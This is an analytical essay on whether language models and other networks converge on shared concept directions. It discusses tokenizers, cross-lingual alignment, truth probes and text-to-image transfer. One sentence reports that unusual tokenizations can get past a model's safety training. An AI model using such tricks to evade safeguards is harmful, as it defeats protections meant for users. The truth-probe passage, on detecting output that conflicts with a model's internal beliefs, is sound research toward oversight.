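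Barenholtz suggests testing cases where a property conflicts with the words that usually go with it, such as a place whose location differs from what its name would suggest. Changing only the word order offers a particularly clean version of this test. "Torvane is 2,000 km north of Madrid" and "Madrid is 2,000 km north of Torvane", where Torvane is an invented town, contain the same words, so their averaged static vectors are identical. A researcher could follow each sentence with another mention of Torvane and apply a probe fitted on real places. If the probe put the town near Scotland after the first sentence and in the Sahara after the second, fixed word associations couldn't explain the difference.

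A training experiment could do the same for facts. In one run, researchers could add thousands of passages that mention Arcturus and Boötes together without saying how they are related, along with similar passages for many other stars and their constellations. In a second run, the added passages would state the relation. If co-occurrence is enough, both runs should produce a good linear map. If the model has to learn the relation, only the second run should.

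Interventions could show whether a model uses a city's location as a spatial coordinate. If moving the city's internal vector north along the latitude direction changed the model's answers about distances and compass directions by the right amounts, that would be hard to attribute to associations with northern vocabulary. Changing a predicted decade is weaker evidence, because intervening on a neuron that only promoted words associated with a decade would have the same effect.

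Even if all three tests succeeded, the concept might still depend on human writing, because a model could learn from text to use a human concept consistently.

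## Effects of tokenizers and of human linguistic conventions

Models trained on different documents still use tokenizers that split text in similar ways, and their training text still follows the conventions of human language. These similarities don't come from the world the documents describe, but either could produce matching concept directions.

### One word as one token or as three

GPT-2 has a single token for "dog". A byte-level model, whose tokens are the individual bytes of the stored text, uses three tokens for it: "d", "o" and "g". Ordinary tokenizers also differ from one another. *SharedSAE* (2026) gives the example of "1989", which is one token in some models and two, "198" and "9", in others.

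The identifiability theorem doesn't apply to such pairs as proved. It compares the vectors that two models store for the same token, and a byte-level model stores no vector for "dog". The word's probability is instead a product of three factors:

p(dog | x) = p(d | x) · p(o | x, d) · p(g | x, d, o).

A byte-level model computes a word's probability as a product with one factor per letter. Each factor comes from a different embedding, because the context grows by a letter each time. The log odds of "dog" over "cat" are a single dot product in GPT-2, but in the byte-level model they depend on five embeddings. Even if the two models gave every possible text the same probability, the proof wouldn't supply a matrix relating their embeddings.

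A small vocabulary causes a second problem. The byte-level model ByT5 has 259 tokens, so the differences between unembeddings span at most 258 dimensions. If the model's vectors had 2,000 dimensions, diversity would fail, and more than 1,700 dimensions of f(x) would have no effect on the output. A male/female direction in such a model couldn't be the difference between the unembeddings of "king" and "queen", because neither word is a single token with its own unembedding. The direction would have to be a pattern in the embeddings or in earlier layers.

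The extension to shared tokens that Marconato and colleagues conjecture would need suitable conditions on the next-token probabilities, which may be hard to meet because a shared token can stand for different things under different tokenizers. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that one tokenizer may keep "dogs" whole while another splits it into "dog" and "s". Suppose that after "She is afraid of", the next word is "dogs" 10% of the time and "dog" 0.1% of the time. Perfect models with these two tokenizers would assign the same probabilities to text, but the first would give the token "dog" a probability of 0.1% and the second would give it 10.1%, because there the token also begins the word "dogs".

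Current models do share many tokens. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared tokenizers' token lists, measuring overlap as the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It often found more than 60% overlap between tokenizer families. The early BERT models were an exception, sharing less than 16% with any other family. Token lists also converge as tokenizers learn from more text. In *How Much is Enough?* (2025), lists built with byte-pair encoding, a common algorithm, shared about 58% of their tokens with a reference list when built from little text and 97% when built from a lot. The tokenization objection is therefore reasonable, because tokenizers are products of word statistics and split text in similar ways for different models.

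### What single-token words hide

Only tokens have unembeddings, so a researcher who compares unembeddings across models can use only words that are single tokens in all of them. This was less of a problem for Lee and colleagues, who compared models with the same tokenizer. When tokenizers differ, restricting the words in this way biases the comparison toward agreement. Tokenizers tend to keep common words whole and split rare ones, and models represent common material more similarly. Merullo and colleagues found better linear maps for frequently mentioned facts, and Bangachev and colleagues found more agreement on common words. The restriction also excludes most words in languages such as Turkish, which builds long words out of many grammatical parts. The most serious problem is that it excludes words that tokenizers split differently, which are the ones a researcher could use to test whether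 the splits matter.

Comparisons of internal vectors can avoid this by matching stretches of text instead of tokens. *SharedSAE* runs several tokenizers on the same passage in parallel. It repeatedly adds a token to the shortest stretch until all the stretches contain the same text, then compares the models' vectors at that point. With the tokenizers of Qwen3, Llama, OLMo-2 and Gemma, a chunk of text had 364 to 374 tokens on average, and all four tokenizers matched at about 348 positions.

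The four tokenizers make at least 93% of their cuts in the same places. Successful transfer between Llama, Qwen and Gemma is therefore weak evidence against the tokenization objection, even though their token lists differ.

Researchers can also average the vectors over a whole sentence, but the number of tokens then affects the result. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) points out that the variation in an average of n vectors shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Sentences can therefore look more alike just because a tokenizer splits them into more tokens.

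### Changing only the tokenizer

The obvious experiment is to train several models that differ only in their tokenizers and transfer concept directions between them. Suitable models exist, but no one seems to have published this experiment.

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about one billion parameters with the same architecture and mixture of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text, but with different tokenizers. Vocabularies ranged from 259 tokens, for the byte-level ByT5 tokenizer, to more than 256,000. The models then answered easy questions containing typing errors, unusual accents and other changes that alter the tokens but not the meaning. Averaged over the types of change, accuracy fell by 17% with the most robust tokenizer, 22% with ByT5 and 27% with the least robust. Identically trained models of 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters did about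 equally well. These results show that tokenizers affect behaviour, but the study didn't examine linear directions in the models' representations.

Two features of the design would complicate using these 14 models to compare directions. Every model trained on about 100 billion tokens, which is about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model but 471 gigabytes for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer. Tokens that appear on several lists also started training with the same vector in each model, so some matching directions might be left over from the start. This shared starting point was sensible for studying behaviour but would bias a study of directions towards agreement.

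A larger experiment, *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers. The choice of tokenizer affected prediction loss in every language, most of all in languages with little training text. However, loss doesn't measure how concepts are arranged inside a model.

Byte-level models provide the best evidence about internal structure. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter byte-level model and had it copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, the model's attention was concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and it returned to the same position while the model wrote several letters in a row. These positions seemed to hold summaries of the preceding letters.

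To check that the summaries were sufficient, they cut the text into short spans and averaged the vectors within each span, which made the sequence about four times shorter. They then ran layers 21 to 27 of the 28-layer model on only the averages. Performance stayed close to normal without retraining. The ordinary model did much worse under the same treatment, though this is less surprising if the averaging merged several words at once.

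So a model can form word-like units without a tokenizer that supplies them. The byte-level model did have some help, though. It received extra vectors for short sequences of bytes, and for the first 30% of training it predicted the next four bytes as an unordered group. It also learned from text with spaces, which are themselves a writing convention.

Other comparisons suggest that tokenizers affect some kinds of knowledge more than others. On a test of manipulating letters and words, the one-billion-parameter byte-level model scored 99.6% and the ordinary one scored 76.4%. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, Dang and co-workers compared ByT5 with mT5, which has the same architecture and training data but an ordinary tokenizer, and found that ByT5 needs more layers to encode the grammatical form of words. A probe at the same layer could therefore find grammatical form in mT5 but miss it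 in ByT5, even if both models eventually represent it.

The objection is strongest for grammatical endings. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) reports that subword tokens line up fairly well with the meaningful parts of words. A tokenizer that split "luckiest" into "lucki" and "est" would give the model a token that marks the superlative. Such tokens don't help explain a shared direction for truthfulness or sentiment, because no single token marks either one.

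A byte-level model makes a fair comparison only if it was trained from scratch. *Bolmo* (2025) describes a byte-level model that was converted from a subword model with less than 1% of a typical training budget. Any directions it shares with subword models could be inherited from the model it was converted from.

Another, less demanding test needs only one model. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) describes a method that feeds a model 50 alternative tokenizations of each of the 1,000 most common English words and measures how far each word's internal vector moves. A researcher could also fit a probe on the standard tokenizations and check whether it still works on the unusual ones. The result may depend on the concept. Geh and co-workers found in 2025 that unusual tokenizations can preserve a text's meaning while getting past a model's safety training, which suggests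 that some learned responses are tied to particular tokens.

### Grammar shared within one multilingual model

The second objection is that shared directions reflect how people talk. Comparing languages is one way to test this, since they have different conventions for describing the same world.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied the eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Aya 23 in 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a linear probe on the middle layer. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the 32 features that most influenced each probe.

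For some concepts, the overlap between languages reached 50%, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. At that level, two lists of 32 share about 21 features. Overlap was greater for concepts that more languages have, such as number. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the Llama probes' average accuracy to 61%, which is near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so a small set of shared features accounts for most of the drop.

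Setting a single feature to a high value often changed the number, gender or tense of a translation, although this didn't work for some concepts. The features for "singular" and "masculine" had 40.6% in common, compared with an average of 13.9% for pairs of different concepts. Words such as the French "il" mark both properties at once, so a partial blend fits the statistics of real sentences.

The result shows that a model can use one direction for many languages, but not that the direction corresponds to something outside language. For grammatical gender, for example, one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark it, yet the word for "table" is feminine in French and masculine in German. A feature that follows the gender of nouns in both languages can't be tracking a property of tables. It might respond mainly to words for people, whose grammatical gender usually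 matches the person's sex. Testing words for people and objects separately would settle this.

Using one feature for several languages also saves parameters, so a multilingual model may share features for reasons unrelated to the structure of the world. More than 90% of Llama 3's training text was English, and Brinkmann and colleagues think its shared concepts are probably biased towards how English handles them.

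Steering experiments show a similar pattern. In *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025) trained vectors that shift a model's representation of text in a language such as Spanish towards its representation of the same text in English. A vector trained for one language also worked in another, and worked better when the model represented the two languages similarly. But each vector represents the difference between a language and English, not a concept. The study also covers few distant pairs, because the researchers chose the six transfers they tested, such as Spanish to German and Japanese to Chinese, for the similarity of the languages.

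The vector that steers a model best may not be the one that depends least on language. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) extracted two kinds of vector from Llama 3.1 for the same concepts, using English questions, French questions and multiple-choice questions. One kind, called concept vectors, produced smaller steering effects but was more stable across the three formats. A strong steering effect in English is therefore weak evidence that the same vector would work in French.

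### Models trained on one language each

Structure shared between models that have each learned only one language is stronger evidence than structure shared within a multilingual model, which can save capacity by using the same representations for several languages. Researchers first looked for such structure in static word embeddings. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) reviews work from 2013 to 2018 that found the word vectors of two languages often differ by little more than a rotation. Some of these studies built bilingual dictionaries by aligning the two spaces without any translated text.

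Zhou and colleagues extended the question to language models. They compared nine small transformers, each trained on a different language, that had the same design but shared no training documents, parameters or token list. For all 36 pairs of models, the researchers computed CKA at the last layer on translated sentences. CKA averaged 0.78 when the translations were correctly paired and 0.17 when they shuffled the pairing. For five larger models from different research groups, trained on English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, the averages were 0.71 and 0.18.

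Part of this gap may come from surface similarities rather than shared concepts. A sentence and its translation tend to have similar lengths and contain the same numbers and names, and shuffling removes those matches too. When Zhou and colleagues compared individual translated words instead of whole sentences, which should reduce the effect of length, CKA was only 0.36, though still far above the 0.03 found after shuffling.

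They next fitted a rotation between each pair of models on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. After rotation, the nearest vector in the other model belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without rotation. With an unrestricted linear map instead of a rotation, the figure was 81.4%. The angles between vectors in one model therefore match those in the other to a considerable extent.

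The last test used facts about capital cities.

1. The English model reads "The capital of France is", and the researchers record its internal vectors at "France".
2. They rotate those vectors into the German model's space, using the rotations already fitted on translated sentences.
3. The German model reads a prompt about another country, such as Italy, and the researchers replace its vectors at the country's name with the rotated ones.
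4. They check whether the German model now gives "Paris" a higher probability.

It did so in 85% of cases. Across German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, the rate ranged from 66% to 85%. Vectors taken from the receiving model itself achieved 76–98%, and random vectors about 50%. The measure counts any rise in the probability of the new capital, even if another city remains the top answer, although Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the model's answer. For each language, they also started the replacement at whichever layer gave the best results, which probably inflates the rates a little.

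This is the strongest evidence here against the tokenization objection, because the models have separate token lists, some of them for different scripts. It also makes it hard to explain the result by one language's conventions. But the experiments moved only representations of whole sentences and of particular countries from one monolingual model to another, not a labelled concept direction such as past tense or truthfulness. The same rotations would make moving one easy to try.

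Linguistic convention still affects the results. CKA was 0.82 for English and German but only 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Syntactic difference between the two languages was the strongest predictor that Zhou and colleagues tested, with a correlation of −0.64. If the models had in common only the world their texts describe, grammar shouldn't matter so much. But the vectors have to encode grammar to predict the next word, and that alone affects CKA.

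Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, give a better idea of how much of the agreement between models is about form. They computed the distance between every pair of sentences in each of 16 models, then correlated the rankings of those distances between models. The correlation was 0.48 across varied sentences, 0.50 within groups of 50 sentences that expressed the same proposition in different words and constructions, and 0.33 within groups that had the same grammatical form but different content.

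Agreement between models is thus at least as high for paraphrases as for sentences with different meanings. Narrower sets of sentences might give lower correlations, but the groups of paraphrases were narrow too. So a good part of the agreement seems to concern the form of the sentences.

Agreement also fell when Wu and Khosla replaced sentences with lists of words, or with "jabberwocky", which has normal grammar but invented words. They suggest that the regularities of natural language support convergence. This result is harder to interpret, because models are trained on little nonsense text and might disagree on it regardless of why they agree on ordinary text.

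### Sorting concepts by how far convention fixes them

The convention objection applies more strongly to some concepts than to others. For example, it applies more to the division of the year into twelve named months, which people chose, than to the poles being colder than the equator. The table lists six concepts, roughly from most to least conventional, with predictions for separate models trained on text from languages or societies with different conventions.

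| Concept | What convention fixes | If directions follow the world | If directions follow convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical number | Which quantities a language marks: English has a singular and a plural, Arabic adds a dual, and Mandarin mostly marks neither | A direction for one versus many appears even in a Mandarin model, and one pair of scissors counts as one | The direction follows word forms, so "scissors" is plural, and it is weak in Mandarin |
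| Calendar months | Names, number and boundaries | With a lunar calendar, seasonal words form a circle on which the month names have no fixed place | Month names form a circle in calendar order whatever the seasons do |
| Kinship | Which relatives share a word: Mandarin has several words where English has "uncle" | Generation, sex and descent have directions in every model | A direction for father's side versus mother's side is strong in Mandarin and weak in English |
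| Colour terms | Where one colour ends and the next begins: Russian has two basic words for blue | Models arrange shades alike, whatever the words | The Russian model separates the two blues more than the English one does |
| Temperature | Units and the zero point | 20°C and 68°F fall at the same place on one direction | The two scales have separate directions |
| Latitude | Units | The same direction orders places in every language, including places within a country | The direction mostly sorts places by language and country |

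A structure can reflect both the world and human convention. Karkada and colleagues trace the circle of months in English text to the time of year, but the circle also depends on a calendar whose months stay in the same seasons. The months of the Islamic calendar move through all the seasons in about 33 years, so a model trained on text dated only by that calendar might well have two circles, one for the seasons and one for the order of the months.

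Experiments so far have tested few of the concepts in the table. Brinkmann and colleagues tested number and other grammatical concepts, all within multilingual models. The only evidence on latitude comes from place names in English. None of the cross-language studies above tested colour, kinship or temperature. The clearest evidence of sharing across languages therefore concerns the most conventional concepts in the table, where it supports the natural abstraction hypothesis least.

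### When conventions follow the world

A defender can reply that conventions are not arbitrary, because people keep the words they find useful, and a word is useful if it summarizes many observations, as a natural abstraction does. Nearly every language has words for water, hands and the sun. Models that learn those concepts from human convention may still be learning about the world that shaped it.

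This is plausible for many words, but it can make the hypothesis impossible to test. If the Russian and English models separated shades of blue in the same way, a defender could say that the boundary is natural. If they separated them differently, the defender could call the boundary conventional and not count the result against the hypothesis.

To avoid this, researchers have to decide which distinctions are natural before looking at the models, and on grounds other than how people talk. For colour, they could measure the light reflected by thousands of leaves, stones, fruits and animals, and look for variables that meet the conditions of mediation and redundancy. If the measurements favoured a boundary between green and red but none within blue, the hypothesis would predict that models of every language share the green/red boundary, and that a boundary within blue appears only in models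 of languages with separate words for two blues. A Russian model without a green/red boundary, or an English model with a sharp boundary within blue, would count against the prediction.

Even this test has a limit, because all languages have human speakers. People have similar eyes, bodies, lifespans and needs, so a convention can be universal among them without being natural for other learners. For example, most people have three types of colour-sensitive cell in the eye, and every language's colour words are based on what those cells can distinguish. Perfect agreement among models of every language would show that a concept doesn't depend on any one language, but it could still depend on traits that humans share.

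## Convergence between models trained on different data

The identifiability theorem compares models that agree on every context, and the translatability theorem for natural latents assumes agreement on the observables. Neither can therefore establish the natural abstraction hypothesis's claim that learners with different data distributions, such as a child, a language model and a warehouse robot, will arrive at many of the same concepts.

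### Identical on the training text, different beyond it

A small example shows how much the training text can leave undetermined. Two models have three-dimensional vectors, and every context in the training text has an embedding of the form (x, 0, 0). The models differ only in the unembedding of "luckiest".

| Token | Unembedding in model 1 | Unembedding in model 2 | Score after (x, 0, 0), both models | Score after (0, 1, 0), model 1 | Score after (0, 1, 0), model 2 |
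|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| easiest | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| lucky | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | x | 0 | 0 |
| luckiest | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | x | 1 | 0 |

The models give the same probabilities throughout the training text, so we could not distinguish them with any amount of text of the same kind. In model 1, "easiest" minus "easy" and "luckiest" minus "lucky" are both (0, 1, 0), which is a superlative direction. In model 2, the same differences are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles.

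The two models' predictions differ when a new context has the embedding (0, 1, 0). The log ratios of superlative to plain form are then 1 and 1 in model 1, but 1 and 0 in model 2. Model 1 gives "luckiest" a probability of about 37%, and model 2 gives it about 17%.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the training contexts span only one of the three dimensions, so the diversity condition fails. In general, if a vector is perpendicular to all the training embeddings, adding it to any unembedding changes no probability in the training text. The text therefore determines directions only within the space those embeddings span. Outside that space, they depend on the training method. For example, a method that shrinks unused components would tend to leave both models with no superlative direction.

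### Unseen contexts and changed probabilities

In the example, both models have learned the right probabilities for every context they saw and differ only on contexts they didn't see. Part of the theorem still holds if two corpora contain different contexts, but any given context has the same probable continuations in both. The proof needs only enough shared contexts for their embeddings to span the whole space. If the models agree on those contexts, a single matrix relates all their unembedding differences, so their word directions match. The proof doesn't determine where each model will place a context that the other has never seen. For example, only one of the models might place a new sentence far along the superlative direction.

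The theorem does not help when the same context has different continuation probabilities in the two datasets. After "He was wearing grey", "trousers" is more likely in a British corpus and "pants" in an American one, so models that fit their own corpus perfectly would make different predictions even for contexts that appear in both.

A direction can survive a change of data that affects all its word pairs alike. Suppose superlatives are twice as probable in the second corpus, relative to their plain forms, in every context. Both log ratios then rise by log 2. If one coordinate of f(x) always equals 1, a model can express the change by adding log 2 to that coordinate of both differences, so they remain equal. If only "easiest" became twice as probable, the two differences would generally stop being parallel. Experiments are needed to show whether real changes in data affect word pairs alike.

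### How much text current models share

Comparisons of existing models can't establish whether models trained on very different data converge, because the training data of existing models isn't different enough. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that fully independent training data is unattainable at the scale of current models. Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on overlapping collections that include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), GitHub, books and Wikipedia. The paper therefore calls models "independently trained" if they have different architectures, objectives and methods of selecting data, even when their sources overlap. I know of no reliable figure for the overlap.

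A calculation with hypothetical numbers illustrates how much overlap in training data matters. Suppose a direction that reflects the world has a 90% chance of appearing in both of two models. A direction that reflects a quirk of the text has a 10% chance of appearing in both if the models were trained on unrelated texts, but an 80% chance if they were trained on mostly the same text. Finding a direction in both models then multiplies the odds that it reflects the world by 9 in the first case, but by only about 1.1 in the second. Adding a third or fourth model trained on the same text barely helps, because a quirk shared by the first two models is likely to appear in the others too.

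*Displacement Geometry* replies that its comparisons between vision and language models involve little direct overlap in training data. It also reports that untrained networks show almost no similarity on its measure, so architecture alone cannot explain the similarity between trained networks. Usama and Chang found high CKA between untrained models, so the result of this control evidently depends on the similarity measure.

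The hypothesis requires learners to form similar abstractions from different data about the same world. Animals are a possible example. No two have seen the same scenes, but Usama and Chang point out that the early visual cortex of many mammals contains similar detectors for edges and orientations, which they attribute to statistics common to all natural images. Later processing, such as planning and movement, differs a great deal between species.

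### Training on languages with no words in common

Researchers can control the overlap completely by generating the data themselves. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) created two artificial languages from branching rules. Each sentence starts as one abstract symbol. Rules then replace every symbol with two others, and after four rounds the sentence has 16 tokens. The languages share the rules for the early rounds but have separate symbols and rules for the later ones. Two sentences are translations of each other if their early rounds are identical.

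Doshi and colleagues trained one small transformer on each language. The models had no sentence or token in common, but sentences that were neighbours in one model's middle layers tended to have translations that were neighbours in the other's. This similarity was weak near the input and output, and stronger when the languages shared more levels.

Their explanation follows from how an ideal predictor would handle such data.

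1. It infers the hidden symbols from the tokens so far, starting at the lowest level and working upwards.
2. It uses the highest symbols it has inferred to predict what comes next, working back down to a token.

The middle of this computation handles the upper levels, which translations share, while both ends handle particular words. The theory also predicts that similarity will appear only once a model has enough data to learn rules up to the shared levels. In experiments with a single model trained on both languages, similarity grew with the size of the training set and was weaker when one language was only a small part of the data.

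This may explain the alignment between real models trained on separate languages, such as English and German. Zhou and colleagues found that alignment and wrote that no existing account predicted it. They also found that it was stronger with more data, larger models and more similar languages, which fits the theory.

This experiment is the clearest evidence in this section that models can converge without shared text. The shared upper rules stand in for the world, and two models trained on different languages generated from those rules learn similarly arranged representations. But the experimenters built a world that already divides into discrete symbols, and both languages describe it with the same hidden rules and frequencies, whereas real corpora in different languages also differ in which subjects they cover and how often. Like other similarity scores, the ones reported here don't show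 that any individual direction recurs across models.

### The same world through different tasks

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained transformers on different data about the same 5,075 real cities. (This is Core Francisco Park, not the Park who studied LLaMA-2 with Choe and Veitch.) The data identify each city only by an arbitrary number and never include its coordinates. The seven tasks are geometric and include finding distances, such as that between city 865 and city 4879, as well as angles, compass directions and the areas of triangles.

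Models trained on single tasks arranged the cities in very different ways. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, the angle task a two-dimensional sheet, and the compass task separate fragments. Linear probes could still recover the coordinates from most of the models. Training on the same task with a different random start also changed the arrangement considerably.

The distance result matters for the hypothesis because models with the same information didn't learn the same geometry. On a flat map, the distances between all pairs of cities determine the whole map, apart from its position, rotation and reflection. The distance data therefore contained nearly everything there was to know about this world, yet the model trained on it learned the arrangement least like the others.

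Training each model on two or three tasks raised average CKA to about 0.85 in the later layers, even between models with no task in common. Park takes this as partial support for Huh and colleagues' argument that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. The seven-task model showed a recognisable world map when Park plotted its vectors along the directions in which they varied most.

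This is encouraging evidence for convergence between broadly trained systems, but all the models were small and had the same architecture, as Park notes. Also, a city in this world has only two properties, its coordinates, and every task depends on them. Text describes many properties at once, and two models could allocate their capacity among them quite differently.

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) compared models trained on the same facts in the same two languages, with the same number of examples split evenly between the languages. The training sets differed in how much of their content appeared in both languages. Models that later recalled facts poorly across languages went through a phase in which they represented examples as similar mainly because of shared language rather than shared meaning. The pattern held across dozens of models. How facts are distributed over texts can therefore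 affect the representation, even when the facts are identical.

### Truth probes on new kinds of statement

Within a single model, if a direction represents a concept, it should also track that concept on inputs unlike those researchers used to find it. Truth probes are the best-known case, because a reliable one could help detect when a model's output conflicts with what the model internally represents as true.

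In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes able to separate true statements from false ones often failed on simple negations of similar statements. Lennart Bürger and co-workers proposed an explanation in 2024. They found that models represent truth along two directions, one that tracks whether a statement is true and another that does the same but reverses its sign when the statement contains a negation.

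| Statement | Truth direction | Direction that reverses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 0 |

On statements without a negation, the two directions always agree, so a probe can use either one or their sum. The sum separates the first two statements perfectly but doesn't separate the last two. As in the three-dimensional example, a difference that matters on new inputs doesn't show up in the training data. Training the probe on both kinds of statement removes the ambiguity between these two directions, but another untested kind of sentence could reveal a third direction.

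The result also affects the transfer experiments. If models A and B both have the reversing direction, a probe that relies on the sum could transfer from A to B and still fail on negations in both. Successful transfer shows that the models share whatever the probe found, which may not be truth.

### When one model uses different directions for the same concept

Doshi and colleagues used the artificial languages to study this failure with a known concept. They trained a single model on both languages, fitted a linear probe for a shared hidden symbol on sentences in one language, and applied it unchanged to the other. When the training data kept the languages apart, the probe didn't transfer well, however much data they used. The model arranged the sentences of both languages in similar shapes, but along different directions. Similarity scores can't detect this failure because they stay the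 same when one of the shapes is rotated.

The probe began to transfer when some training sentences mixed the languages. If each shared unit has a probability ε of appearing in the other language, P training sentences contain about εP useful pairings. The amount of data needed should therefore grow in proportion to 1/ε, and the experiments roughly followed this rule. Some of the features that Brinkmann and colleagues found in several languages may exist because real web text often mixes languages too.

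Park's model fails differently. Park trained it on all seven tasks, then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic by training it further on pairs of tasks. A probe fitted on 4,000 real cities located the new ones reasonably well unless one of the two tasks was measuring distance, in which case its errors were nearly ten times as large. When the invented cities were in the training data from the start, the probe located them as well as any others. How a model learns a fact can therefore affect whether it represents that fact along the usual direction.

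Maps between models have similar limits. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) used rotations to bring five language models from four organizations into one space. At the final layer, searching another model for the match to a text found the correct one 91–93% of the time. The shared space also worked for ordinary English with unfamiliar grammar, but it failed in the middle layers, and it failed for mathematical and logical notation, which may fall outside what the map has learned to match. Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, reports successful translation between networks that differ in architecture, training and even kind of data, provided the data have the same meaning, as images and their captions do.

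### How the Jacobian lens works

Training on images instead of text changes the data far more than switching to another language does. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) compared language models with image classifiers trained without any text. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool that Wes Gurnee and co-workers introduced earlier in 2026, to compare how directions inside the models affect the output.

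The lens assigns every word a vector at an intermediate layer, in three steps.

1. Add a small vector δ to the model's internal vector at that layer and see how the final-layer vector changes. For small δ, the change is approximately Jδ, where J is a matrix called the Jacobian.
2. Average J over many texts and positions, including the effect on later tokens.
3. Take the word's unembedding u. The push changes the word's score by about u·(Jδ), which equals (Jᵀu)·δ. The word's lens vector is Jᵀu.

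For example, let J = [[1, 2], [0, 1]] and u = (1, 1). The lens vector is (1, 3). A push of δ = (0, 0.1) moves the final vector by (0.2, 0.1), which raises the score by 0.3, the same as (1, 3)·(0, 0.1). A push along the lens vector raises the word's score more than any other push of the same length.

A lens vector maps a change in a model's internal vector to a number, so it transforms like probe weights when the model's coordinates change. Murphy and Brostow also use it as a steering vector by adding it to a layer's internal vectors. This is justified only if lengths and angles in that layer are meaningful, a condition they address in their account of causes.

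### Agreement among 23 language models

Murphy and Brostow computed lens vectors for 1,456 English words in 23 models from five families: Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. The models ranged from 160 million to 32 billion parameters. All the words were single tokens in every family, so the sample favours common words. The CKA scores below are for late layers, averaged over 207 pairs of models from different families. They used a version of CKA that corrects for chance similarity, and compared layers at the same relative depth instead of searching for the best match.

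| What they compared | CKA |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 0.78 |
| Lens vectors after removing word co-occurrence and GloVe similarities | 0.72 |
| Unembeddings alone | 0.64 |
| Lens vectors with trained unembeddings but random layers (ten models) | 0.57 |
| Lens vectors with the words shuffled | 0.002 |

The trained layers therefore add agreement beyond what the unembeddings already have. The second row is only a partial test of the co-occurrence objection, because the counts came from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text and the models were trained on far more.

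To test steering, they fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to carry the lens vectors of 300 other words from one model to the other. They then compared the vectors' side effects on about 2,500 other words. For example, pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". The side effects of a carried vector had a correlation of 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own vector at middle layers, and 0.72 at late layers. The best unrestricted linear map achieved 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation achieved 92% of its correlation. Maps fitted on shuffled words produced no correlation.

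That figure compares two maps rather than two models. When each model was steered with its own vector for a word, the side effects correlated at only about 0.44 to 0.51 across families, so the models' responses to the same concept are recognisably similar but far from identical.

A rotation fitted only on words also transferred vectors for seven behavioural traits between chat models from different developers. On average, the transferred vectors had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. Transferring traits is closer to what alignment researchers need than transferring "elephant", but this rotation was fitted on ordinary internal vectors rather than lens vectors.

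### From text to images and back

The first test with images used Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. Murphy and Brostow took the "elephant" vector minus the "dog" vector from a text-only Llama model, rotated it into Qwen3-VL's image processing, and added it to a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL then answered "elephant". Across 24 such swaps and four source models, the method succeeded 87% of the time. When they changed only half of a picture with two dogs, the answer usually changed only for that half. But Qwen3-VL learned from images paired with text, so its vision system could have acquired this arrangement from language.

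Image classifiers avoid that problem. Murphy and Brostow used 19 classifiers trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, into 1,000 numbered classes. The training data did not include the names of the classes. Each class has a row of output weights, which serves as its unembedding and gives the class its own lens vector.

They fitted rotations on nearly 600 image classes, pairing each class with a word by its English name, and tested them on 120 others. They excluded close relatives of the test classes from the fitting. Directions transferred both ways in all 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model. On average, a vector from a language model raised the odds of the right image class about twentyfold, and a vector from a classifier raised the odds of the right word by about as much.

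The carried vectors had a real effect, but on a logarithmic scale it was only 23% as large as that of a classifier's own vectors in one direction and 20% in the other. Two-thirds of the increase went to related classes. The intended class rose more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. So most of what carried over was the general category, such as "some kind of bird", and a smaller part was specific to the class.

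Video classifiers gave similar results. A rotation fitted on some actions could make a different video model output the label of an action left out of the fitting. One of these models was a convolutional network, an older design without a transformer's attention steps, and it matched the transformers at least as closely as they matched one another.

### What the image classifiers learned from people

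The classifiers learned human categories even though they were not trained on text. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database of English words, and more than a hundred of them are dog breeds. The training labels therefore group photographs the way people name them. A network trained to separate terriers from spaniels will represent that distinction, whether or not it would be useful to a system trained for another purpose.

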